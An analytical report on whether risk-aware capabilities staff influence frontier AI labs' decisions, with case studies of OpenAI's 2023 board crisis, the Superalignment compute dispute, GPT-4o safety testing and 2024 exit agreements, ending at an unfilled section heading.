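# Do risk-aware capabilities staff make frontier AI labs' decisions safer?

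## The claim, and how staff are supposed to influence a lab

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three have expressed concern that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and some of their employees took the job because they share that concern. Some of these employees are safety staff, who are assigned to make models safe or measure their dangers, and others are capabilities staff, the researchers and engineers who make models more capable or turn them into products. This report calls a capabilities researcher risk-aware if they take the chance of catastrophe seriously. Such a researcher is in an odd position, because by their own account their work may bring the danger closer.

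The usual defence of risk-aware people who work on capabilities is that they make a lab behave better by improving its culture, objecting to bad decisions and restraining its leaders. On this view, a lab staffed by people who never think about catastrophe would do worse. People who worry about AI have argued over this since at least 2023, mostly in career advice and on internet forums, and mostly from general principles.

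### The case for taking the job

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, has published two rather different versions of *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). In the first, it told readers that a good employee could become part of an organisation's "conscience", guide its culture towards taking risks seriously and, on seeing something really harmful, consider organising complaints, blowing the whistle or resigning. It also warned that employees would probably not influence many specific decisions unless they were very senior. The main reasons it gave for joining a lab were skills, connections and the work of the safety teams, and influence was secondary.

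80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* includes a bolder case. The organisation asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should be open to capabilities work, and eleven replied. Expert 8 thought that much of the good safety researchers do comes from their influence on norms and organisations, more than from their research. People in other fields will have to absorb and apply safety findings, so it helps if some of them already care. Expert 8 also thought that one more capabilities researcher would do little harm. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person adds roughly a six-thousandth to the effort.

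One forum commenter, replying to Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024), went further and argued that beliefs inside an organisation tend to converge, so a persuasive colleague who keeps raising the danger shifts what everyone else believes. The commenter saw two advantages in doing this from a capabilities team. Capabilities staff may see development work that the lab does not show its safety staff, which gives them more to object to or blow the whistle on. Colleagues also find it harder to dismiss an engineer who talks about catastrophe than a "safety person" whose job is to worry about it.

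The strongest version of the claim rests on a comparison between a worried engineer and the next candidate for the job. The lab will train the model whichever of them it hires, and both would do about the same work, but the next candidate probably wouldn't be worried about the risks.

### The case against

80,000 Hours became more cautious when it revised its review in 2024, after OpenAI's board had tried and failed to remove the chief executive and several senior safety staff had resigned. In the new version, it says that a wish to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join. It also says that internal complaints and resignations will probably make no difference in many cases, and could backfire. It recommends avoiding jobs that mainly make the company more successful or its models more powerful, unless the applicant strongly trusts the company's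 leadership and structures.

The review also disputes the half of the asymmetry that treats capabilities staff as replaceable. It argues that a job offer is evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the next candidate, and that high salaries and fast hiring suggest labs are short of talent. Expert 9 in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* makes a related point against the figure of one six-thousandth: a few top researchers and engineers account for a large part of all progress, so an average over conference authors is a poor guide to the people a frontier lab hires. Both versions of the review also say that criticism carries more weight when it comes from a high performer. If so, the people with the most influence are also the ones whose work speeds the lab up most.

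Expert 3 thinks the harm of doing capabilities work easily outweighs the benefit, because the work directly hastens a disaster, while any effect on the culture of AI researchers is secondary. In this view, conscientious people who take the job also give up the influence they could have by visibly refusing to do the work until someone has a better plan for making it safe.

Ellen also argues that looking serious about safety gives labs legitimacy, which helps them recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and win customers, and that managers can move people onto work they never signed up for. He is writing about safety research, but capabilities staff who are known to worry may give a lab the same legitimacy and supply labour as well. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, accepts much of this while explaining why he was joining a lab, to work on the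 character of Anthropic's models. He writes that a worker should expect, by default, to strengthen whatever direction the institution already has, and that an employee's presence may signal more endorsement than the employee feels. He thinks particular people can still outweigh that default, and that one has to judge case by case.

Hardly anyone denies that an insider sometimes changes something at a lab, or that capabilities work speeds up AI development. Most of this disagreement is about how large these effects are, and nobody in these exchanges measured either one.

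### Who decides what

Inside a lab, pretraining researchers run the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Other teams then train the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks, and product engineers build products with the resulting model. Safety staff test the model and work on its behaviour. Labs also have security, policy, legal and sales teams.

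Few of these people make the decisions that outsiders hear about. Training a single model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. In *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings commentary, a venture capitalist who invests in AI concedes that company leaders control those budgets and that perhaps no employee can stop a release alone. Executives also approve large contracts, including those with armed forces. Decisions about safety rules can go above executives. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets out the safeguards its models need as they grow more capable, and Carlsmith mentions that changes to it involve approval by the board or by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a say in who sits on that board.

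Staff nonetheless supply nearly everything these decisions are based on. They write up the test results, estimate how long another round of testing would take, and draft the rule that the board later approves.

### Engineering choices, voice and exit

The most ordinary way staff influence a lab is through their work. An engineer chooses which tests to run, whether a model's odd behaviour deserves a bug report, and whether training should reward only a model's answers or also how its reasoning looks. Many such choices never reach an executive. According to Brookings, even relatively new hires affect which features a lab prioritises and how it tests a new model. This kind of influence requires little seniority or courage, and it leaves almost no public record.

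The economist Albert Hirschman named the other two in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse, people can leave, which is exit, or stay and try to change it, which is voice. Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives voice time to work. In a lab, voice can be a remark in a meeting, a memo to an executive, a petition or an open letter. Whistleblowing is voice that bypasses the lab's leaders and goes to regulators or the public. Voice takes skill, and 80,000 Hours warns that someone who argues badly can leave colleagues thinking the case for caution is weak. Expert 10 in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* recommends that employees spend at least 95% of their working time doing the job well and the rest questioning the company.

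When one employee resigns, the lab has to find a replacement and perhaps deal with some bad press. A credible threat by many people to leave at once puts far more pressure on it. In November 2023, a staff letter making such a threat helped to bring back the chief executive OpenAI's board had just fired. Hirschman thought voice, or objecting from inside, worked best when exit was also possible. But people who leave can no longer threaten to leave or object from inside.

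He also argued that someone who belongs to an organisation that harms the public may find it harder to leave as things get worse, because their restraining presence seems more necessary. A risk-aware researcher can use the same reasoning to justify staying at a lab however harmful it becomes.

### Leverage, and how a lab can lose it

Staff have leverage when they can harm leaders' interests by withholding or imposing something. The argument that capabilities staff have more leverage than safety staff rests mainly on their scarcity. The Brookings commentary repeats an AI technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, and says that standout researchers earned $5 million or more a year. Its author says the number of people has grown since that guess, but he still thinks losing staff could be fatal to a lab. A pretraining team can also prevent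 a release by declining to train the model, while a lab might release a model over its safety team's objections.

Hirschman's book gives a second reason, close to the forum commenter's. Writing about American officials who doubted the Vietnam War, he noted that a government can make a doubter its official dissenter, whose views everyone can then predict and discount. Safety teams run some risk of this, but safety staff often hold the test results and may have a formal place in the release process that a pretraining researcher lacks.

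Staff have power because their skills are scarce, but they may use it to seek higher pay or a particular boss rather than safer decisions. That power lasts only as long as the skills stay scarce, and labs are trying to automate the work.

Pay can make it easier or harder for staff to leave a lab. Fortune (2026) reported that Google and Meta were offering AI researchers large stock packages with accelerated vesting, which lets employees own the shares sooner, sometimes within months. Such offers make leaving a rival lab easier financially. But OpenAI and Anthropic had both talked about listing their shares within a year or two, which gives their staff a reason to stay. 80,000 Hours uses the common term "golden handcuffs" for pay that keeps people in a job after they think they should have left. Employees who cannot afford to leave have less leverage when they threaten to quit, and those whose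 wealth depends on the share price have a reason to raise fewer objections in the first place.

Exit can also weaken the employees who stay. In evaporative cooling, the most worried employees leave first, so those who remain are less worried on average. The next person to object then has fewer supporters, and the next most worried employee has more reason to leave. Hirschman had seen this pattern among customers. Those who care most about quality are the most likely to complain, but they also tend to leave early.

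Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, estimated in August 2024 that nearly half of the company's staff working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left, as Fortune (2025) recounted. He also told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on such risks. The estimate of departures comes from one critic, and it may not apply to capabilities teams because it covers people who worked on risk. We also can't tell from a count of departures which decisions would have gone differently if those people had stayed.

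Concern about risk can also fade inside a lab without anyone resigning. Expert 4 in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* would not be surprised to hear of someone who joined a lab to learn, made friends among AI researchers and ended up thinking the risk overblown, "without ever encountering an argument" they would have accepted at the start. Expert 1 had seen people at such labs come to think that making AI safe will be fairly easy, and suspected motivated reasoning. Carlsmith plans to stay in touch with people who disagree with his new colleagues, but he won't promise that his views will never move towards his colleagues', since they might be right. It is hard to tell from outside whether someone whose views change in this way was persuaded by arguments or simply drifted towards their colleagues' views.

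### Measuring influence

A risk-aware employee influenced a decision if the lab would have decided differently with a less worried person in the same job. This counterfactual involves a replacement because the lab would have filled the job anyway.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mid-level engineer objects four times a year when the lab is about to take what looks like a needless risk. Someone with the power to change the decision hears half of these objections, and one in ten of those changes the outcome. That makes 4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2 changed decisions a year, or one every five years. Suppose also that a less worried replacement would object a quarter as often, with the same success, and so change 0.05 decisions a year. The engineer's own influence is the remaining 0.15, or about one decision every seven years.

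Now suppose a senior research lead faces ten such decisions a year, gets a hearing on eight and gets their way on a quarter of those. That is two decisions a year, before subtracting what a replacement would have achieved. The gap fits Expert 4's advice to take a capabilities job in order to lobby from inside only if the job is very senior. Expert 4 also points out that if powerful AI arrives soon, worried people have less time to reach such positions.

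These sums treat all decisions as equally important, but one change to how a lab trains its models could matter more than a hundred small delays, and an objection that backfires should count as negative. They also leave out how much the engineer's ordinary work speeds up the lab. Expert 11 did try to estimate how much influence would outweigh that speedup. The aim, in this view, is to improve good faith between the major labs, and a capabilities job is probably worth taking if the employee can, without deception, make one lab's estimate of the chance that another will betray it 1% lower. A 0.1% reduction might be too little. Such a change would be hard to measure, but few others in the debate have proposed any threshold.

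Real events rarely supply the numbers, mainly because leaders and staff often want the same thing. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 over safety-related differences, and the company has since attracted many people with similar concerns. If it delays a release and its staff favoured the delay, an observer can't tell from the event whether their influence was large or nil, which is known as the attribution problem.

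The public record can understate or overstate staff influence. An executive who expects an uproar may never propose the plan that would have caused one, which leaves nothing to record. Newspapers seldom report an objection that succeeds quietly, while a failed one may end in a resignation letter, so the public cases probably make objecting look less effective than it is. But a company may also prefer to credit its conscientious staff with a decision it made for legal or commercial reasons.

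The most informative cases are therefore those in which staff and leaders wanted different things, and in which there is evidence of what each wanted before the decision. Five questions apply to any of them:

1. Who objected, and how many of them were there?
2. In what role did they work? An objection from a safety researcher is poor evidence about what capabilities staff can do.
3. Which decision was at stake, and who had the power to make it?
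4. What did the leaders do, as distinct from what they promised or said they had heard?
5. What else could explain the outcome, such as a competitor's move, a lawsuit, pressure from customers or government, or a plan the leaders already had?

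## OpenAI staff and the return of Sam Altman, November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and nearly every employee threatened to quit unless he came back. He returned to the job within five days. This is the clearest case of a frontier lab's staff helping to reverse a decision by its highest authority.

### Five days

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most work as well as people can) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money, but the nonprofit's board still governed the whole organisation and could dismiss its chief executive. Most directors were independent and owned no shares, and on paper the board could make decisions that lost investors and employees money. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on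 from its CEO fiasco*, recalls that both groups had agreed in writing that OpenAI's charter came first, even at the expense of their own financial stake.

The board had six members that autumn: Altman, his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist, testified in October 2025 that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. He said it had seemed impossible until several directors left and Altman's friends no longer had an obvious majority. At the outsiders' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

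On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman was leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023). It made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, then told staff in a memo that the cause was "a breakdown in communication" and had nothing to do with the company's finances, safety or security.

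Over the weekend, Altman negotiated with the board about returning. Executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without him, and that this would go against its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner answered, in effect, that destroying it would be consistent with the mission. The directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed it and remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", but the talks soon ended over practical obstacles. Late on Sunday the board replaced Murati as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleague who wanted to follow them.

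The staff letter reached the board on Monday. The signatories wrote that they might resign and join Microsoft, and that they would do so "imminently" unless all the directors resigned, Altman and Brockman returned, and the board appointed two new lead independent directors, such as the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former congressman Will Hurd. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) put the count at 505 signatures early on and more than 700 that afternoon. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*. Murati's name was first on the list, and Sutskever, who had voted for the firing three days earlier, also signed.

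The two sides settled late on Tuesday. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* reported that Altman's camp had originally wanted every director gone, and that the board won some concessions by holding out. D'Angelo kept his seat, and the departing directors had a say in who replaced them. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and the board also promised an independent investigation. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined D'Angelo on it. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

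### Whether the firing was about safety

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's published summary, WilmerHale found that the firing "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or concerns about the pace of development or the company's finances, but from a loss of trust between Altman and the directors. The lawyers concluded that the board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" and the directors had rushed the decision without giving him a chance to respond. OpenAI did not release the full report (Magzter, *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*), so outsiders can't see how the lawyers distinguished a safety concern from a loss of trust.

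The directors distrusted Altman partly over safety procedures. In The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so directors couldn't tell how well these worked. She also said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Piedmont Exedra reported that McCauley testified about lies and resistance to oversight at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety "to get a lot higher". But in *AI, US-China relations, and lessons from the OpenAI board* (Greenberg, 2025), Toner said that the popular story of a frightened board trying to slow down progress was "not at all connected to reality".

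These accounts are compatible. A board can lose faith in a chief executive partly because he misreports safety procedures, without thinking that any particular product is dangerous. The review's published summary rules out "product safety or security" as the source of the decision. Taylor and Summers made a broader claim when they answered the former directors in *The Economist*. They wrote that the review had rejected the idea that "any kind of AI safety concern" made it necessary to replace Altman (quoted in Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*).

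The safety evidence in Sutskever's memo was also thin. One passage concerned whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, needed to go through an internal safety review. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether it had. He had relied on Murati's word, and it "didn't occur" to him to ask the other colleagues involved. Murati, whose complaints about Altman went back to at least 2022, testified that her concerns were "completely management related" (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*).

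Most of this testimony comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, another co-founder, accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury sided with Altman and OpenAI and that Musk said he would appeal. The witnesses had interests of their own. Murati now runs a rival company, and Sutskever has also founded one. When he testified, Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers.

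### Why almost everyone signed

When the letter went round, most employees knew very little about the board's reasons. On Sunday the directors had added only that Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he "never got clarity" on what Altman had been less than candid about, according to the trial report *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Platformer blamed the board's defeat on its silence. The directors had concentrated on acting before Altman could stop them and had barely planned for the staff's reaction. Sutskever said he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

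Staff instead heard what was going on from other people. McCauley testified that directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". According to Toner, employees heard that the only two options were Altman's immediate return with a board of his choosing or the destruction of the company.

Ignorance probably explains many signatures, but not those of the people who knew most. Murati had supplied much of the board's evidence. On Sunday night she texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he couldn't be chief executive. Yet she testified that she had wanted him to stay and had pressed the board for a fuller explanation, according to The Law Reporters' *Former Tech Chief Accuses Altman of Sowing ‘Chaos’, Distrust Among Executives*.

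Money gave many employees a reason to want Altman back. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion. The Information reported that by Saturday three former employees who had planned to sell expected the deal to collapse or go through at a lower price. After Altman returned, it reported that the sale was expected to go ahead, with investors due to buy up to $1 billion of stock, or perhaps more. Toner thinks the sale influenced some people. It would be surprising if it hadn't, but 97% of a fast-growing company's staff must include many recent hires with few shares to sell. Even among employees with more shares, the sale's influence is hard to separate from other motives, since anyone who wanted the company to survive for other reasons wanted the same outcome as the sellers.

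Some employees also felt pressure to sign, according to Business Insider interviews relayed in Wccftech's *OpenAI employees did not want to work for Microsoft*. Toner says people who had seen Altman retaliate against critics were afraid to oppose his return. One commenter in the forum discussion *Why did OpenAI employees sign* compared the result to communist elections in which the party won 99% of the vote. If Altman was likely to return, nobody would want to be among the few who hadn't asked for him back.

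This pressure must have grown with the number of signatures. The first 505 employees to sign would have had plenty of company if they had refused, but few colleagues were still holding out after 700 had signed. The first 505 signatures are therefore better evidence of what employees wanted than the 242 that followed, and they already represented about two-thirds of the staff.

It is harder to tell whether staff acted out of loyalty or fear for the company. Hundreds of employees posted hearts in support of Altman, or the sentence "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which could express devotion to Altman or to one another. Murati testified that the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (The Verge, 2026). Sutskever said he hadn't wanted the company destroyed. Toner, who was on the other side of the dispute, also thinks fear of collapse led many people to go along with Altman's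 return.

That fear was reasonable, and the letter made it more so. Each new signature made it more likely that OpenAI would lose most of its staff if Altman stayed away, which gave the next employee a better reason to sign. The letter worked even though few people wanted to carry out its threat to join Microsoft. A former employee later called the threat a bluff, and DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) relayed that staff disliked Microsoft's culture and expected to lose money by moving.

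Some signatories sincerely thought that Altman's return was better for the mission. In the letter, they accused the board of having "undermined our mission and company", though people who wanted Altman back for other reasons might have written the same. Rosie Campbell's testimony is more informative. Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She became a critic of OpenAI's direction and left after it disbanded her team, so she had no obvious reason to flatter the company in court.

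### What the letter says about staff power

The directors gave way about a day after the letter arrived, but staff weren't the only people pushing them. Investors were exploring legal action, and OpenAI's customers had begun to approach Anthropic and other rivals. Altman was already negotiating his return before the letter was published. Microsoft's offer made the threat much more credible, because employees could leave without risking unemployment or splitting up their teams. On Monday night the directors were still prepared to find out whether people would quit. Murati had told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". Hetzner thinks the threat of mass departures decided the matter, and that Nadella's job guarantee left the board no choice. That seems right, but it means staff won with the backing of their own executives and of a company large enough to hire all of them.

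Their power also depended heavily on researchers. The 747 signatories came from across the company, so the total doesn't directly measure support among capabilities staff. But on Monday morning, Murati asked Nadella for a public statement of support because it was "very important that we don't lose researchers" to Google DeepMind or Musk. Her request fits the argument that people with scarce technical skills have the most leverage.

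The employees used that leverage to protect the chief executive from the board, which was supposed to restrain him. Altman even discussed with Murati when to send the board the letter. The employees removed one of the few formal restraints on a leader, though they did not agree on why. The usual argument for risk-aware people taking capabilities jobs is that employees will do the opposite and hold back leaders who want to move too fast. Toner concluded that a structure designed to put the public interest first was "not at all sufficient" under that kind of pressure. Any later director who considers firing a popular chief executive has to expect the same response.

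The response of OpenAI's staff gives some reason to think they didn't care about safety, or at least cared less than they said. The forum commenter who mentioned communist elections inferred that nearly all of them opposed the charter, because the board existed to stop financial interests from ruling the company. Employees had accepted that the charter came before their shares, but when the board used its main power under that arrangement, they demanded its resignation instead of an explanation.

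But the inference assumes employees could see that the charter favoured the board. The directors had given no safety reason, and a senior executive had told staff in writing that safety wasn't the issue. A risk-aware employee had to weigh an unexplained firing against the likely break-up of the lab, and Campbell's case shows that concern about safety could lead someone to sign. The letter is therefore weak evidence of what the signatories would have done if the board had said publicly that Altman was misleading it about safety processes.

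The letter does count against another part of the defence, the idea that risk-aware people make a lab decide differently. Most employees signed it, whether or not they were worried about AI risk. If a hundred of the signatories had refused because of that worry, 647 of 770 people, or 84%, would still have threatened to leave, and the board would have faced much the same choice. By the counterfactual test, the ordinary risk-aware employee had close to zero influence on this decision.

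Employees could also use Campbell's reasoning in almost any serious dispute. If a careful lab is better than its rivals, its worried employees have a reason to prevent its collapse, even if that means giving in to the leader they want to restrain. Hirschman's point about people who stay in harmful organisations applies here too.

Murati might have changed what the staff believed. Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team that her own conversations with the board had been a significant factor in the firing. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, and "she didn't realize ...". It is impossible to know whether an open account from Murati would have split the staff, but it would have given them a reason for the firing from a colleague they trusted, which neither the directors nor the safety staff could easily provide.

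### The people who did not sign

By the end of Monday, 23 employees had not signed. Field gives a later total of more than 750 signatures, so the final number of non-signers was probably a little lower. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who did not sign, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the two most senior people who didn't sign were Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, and Jan Leike. Leike and Sutskever led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Aschenbrenner was a member of that team.

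Their refusal to sign the letter didn't mean they supported the board. By Monday morning, Aschenbrenner thought the directors should probably resign because they had lost the staff's trust. He objected to the letter because it didn't call for an independent board, although it did ask for two independent directors. Leike posted publicly that the board should resign.

There are some signs that safety researchers were less willing to sign than their colleagues. An OpenAI paper on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, had nine authors who were still at the company. Forum users found five of them, including Sutskever, on an early list of 702 signatories. At the company-wide rate of about 91%, eight would have signed. But nine people from one paper are a tiny sample, and dozens of employees signed after that count. Some people may also not have signed because they were travelling,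 wanted to stay out of the dispute or disliked the wording.

The non-signers' later departures are also hard to interpret. Aschenbrenner says that before OpenAI fired him in 2024, a company lawyer asked whether he and the superalignment team were loyal and what he had done during the board crisis. OpenAI told staff that it had fired him for leaking. TheZvi, in *OpenAI #8*, took the lawyer's questions as a sign that OpenAI saw anything short of blind loyalty as a threat. Karpathy and Leike had also left by the time Aschenbrenner spoke to Patel. These departures can't show whether not signing damaged someone's position at OpenAI or whether the non-signers already had doubts that would have led them to leave anyway.

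## Safety resignations and exit agreements at OpenAI, 2024

Six months after the staff letter that helped bring Altman back, OpenAI's leaders faced two more sets of complaints. Safety researchers said the company had denied them promised computing power and rushed the tests of a new model. Current and former employees objected that the exit agreements people signed on leaving stopped them from criticising OpenAI. The company dropped the agreements for most people within a week of the first news report. It answered the safety researchers' complaints mainly with promises, and there is little public sign that it kept them.

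### The promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team that Sutskever and Leike would lead. It pledged to give this work 20% of the computing power it had already secured, over four years. In a 2026 New Yorker investigation, excerpted at length in TheZvi's *OpenAI #16*, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz put the pledge's potential value at more than a billion dollars. Leike told them the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool". If so, worried employees had some leverage before anyone resigned, because leaders were willing to make a large public promise to keep them.

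Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six people familiar with the Superalignment team who said it never got close to the promised 20%. Executives set each team's share in a quarterly budget, and researchers could request extra "flex" capacity between budgets. OpenAI routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Murati was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

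One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could mean a fifth of the July 2023 total every year, a twentieth a year for four years, or very little until the final year. OpenAI's supply of chips was growing, so a fixed amount of compute would become a smaller share of the company's total. To use invented numbers, if the company had secured 100 units by July 2023 and had 250 a year later, a twentieth of the original total would be 5 units, or 2% of the new one. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told Farrow and Marantz that it got 1% to 2% of the company's compute. In the invented example, that is between half and all of what an even split over four years would require.

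Other evidence makes it unlikely that OpenAI was on schedule. When Leike complained, Murati told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic. A researcher on the team said most of the team's allocation was on the oldest chips. OpenAI disputes that it kept better hardware for work that made money. It disbanded the team after ten months, with more than three of the promised four years left.

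Five of Kahn's sources said the compute shortage got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, while another said it had existed from the start. Sutskever never returned to work after the crisis, and the sources thought he had been the only person on the team with enough standing to win arguments over compute. He had earned much of that standing by making AI more capable, which supports the idea that capabilities work gives influence to someone worried about risk. He seems to have lost that standing by voting to fire Altman.

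### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, adopted in 2023, sets out tests for catastrophic dangers. The framework's first big trial was GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT. Three people told The Washington Post that safety staff felt pressure to speed through the tests to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. The company invited employees to a launch party before testing had begun. Some employees complained, but the testers compressed the evaluations into one week.

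A representative of the preparedness team gave a milder account. He said a week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing had been tight and that the team had since agreed not to do it that way again. In April, he had agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the team found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also rehearsed the tests and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

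The fallback plan is a modest example of insiders restraining a launch. Under the plan, the test results could affect which version OpenAI released, but not when. Employees expected the model to pass, so the episode is weak evidence of whether leaders would have honoured the plan if the model had failed.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process". She said it had held back some multimedia features for further safety work and would allow more time in future. OpenAI also said that more than 70 outside experts had helped assess GPT-4o's risks. It published the full safety report, the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), on 8 August, almost three months after launching the model.

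Held's promise of more time doesn't seem to have lasted. In April 2025, TechBriefly (2025) relayed complaints that testers had less than a week to assess o3, a later model. They had six months for GPT-4, and found some of its worrying capabilities only after two months.

### Two resignations

On 14 May 2024, the day after GPT-4o's launch, Sutskever announced that he was leaving OpenAI. His farewell contained no protest, and he wrote that he was confident the company would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Hetzner (2024) understood him to be leaving for a personal project. On this evidence, his resignation doesn't count as an objection. However, polite farewells from that period are weak evidence of what people thought, because the exit agreements gave anyone leaving OpenAI a strong reason to sound positive.

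Leike was much blunter on 17 May. In *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported his account of a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders over priorities, which had reached "a breaking point". He wanted the company to put far more effort into security, monitoring and preparing for its next models. He ended by asking his former colleagues to do what he couldn't as an executive and leader of a safety team: "I believe you can 'ship' the cultural change that's needed."

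In reply, Altman agreed with Leike that "we have a lot more to do". He and Brockman then issued a longer statement, which did not mention the 20% compute commitment. They said that OpenAI needed to keep improving its safety work as models advanced, and that delaying releases to do so would be acceptable. They put more weight on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theories about how to control future ones.

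OpenAI moved the team's 25 or so members to other research groups. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, thought critics had good reason to be sceptical, but also considered the company's case for integrating these researchers with other staff. Spreading them out could give them more say in everyday engineering choices, though they would no longer have a leader asking for computing power on their behalf. Many left before the effects were clear. In August, Fortune listed further departures, including that of John Schulman, the co-founder who had taken over Leike's responsibilities.

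### The exit agreements

Many OpenAI employees earned more in "profit participation units" than in salary. These units were somewhat like shares, but employees could sell them only in sales organised by the company. Under the paperwork employees signed when they joined, anyone who left had 60 days to sign a "general release" or lose all their units, including vested units that should already have been their own.

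A general release usually only waives legal claims. OpenAI's also included a non-disparagement agreement that barred people from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. In the first report on the agreements, for the news site Vox, Kelsey Piper wrote that "even acknowledging that the NDA [non-disclosure agreement] exists is a violation of it" (quoted by Willison). People who had signed therefore couldn't warn colleagues who were still at OpenAI about it.

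In two cases that Vox examined, OpenAI gave departing employees seven days to sign their exit agreements. After one former employee refused and hired a lawyer, the company stopped saying that it could cancel his equity units and said instead that he wouldn't be able to sell them. This threat was nearly as serious because the units had no other market. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reported that such agreements bound hundreds of former employees and that many current employees did not know about them.

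Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher, exposed the arrangement. He quit in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as AI became more powerful, and he refused to sign the exit agreement. The units he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. A person close to the company told Vox they didn't know of anyone who had refused before him. Piper's story appeared on 17 May, the same day as Leike's posts.

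Altman apologised the next day. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested units, that he hadn't known about the provision and that the company had already been fixing its paperwork for about a month. He invited worried former employees to contact him. On 22 May, Vox published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' units. His signature made his explanation harder to accept, though it doesn't prove that he read the clause. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a court declaration reported by Fortune (2025) that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor.

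Sources inside OpenAI told Vox that Piper's first story had caused a "firestorm" there. Altman and other executives answered questions about the contract at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). OpenAI removed the clause from its standard paperwork and, on 23 May, six days after the story, told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company also released most of them from their promises not to criticise it. The exceptions were people whose agreements also stopped OpenAI from criticising them.

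### The Right to Warn letter

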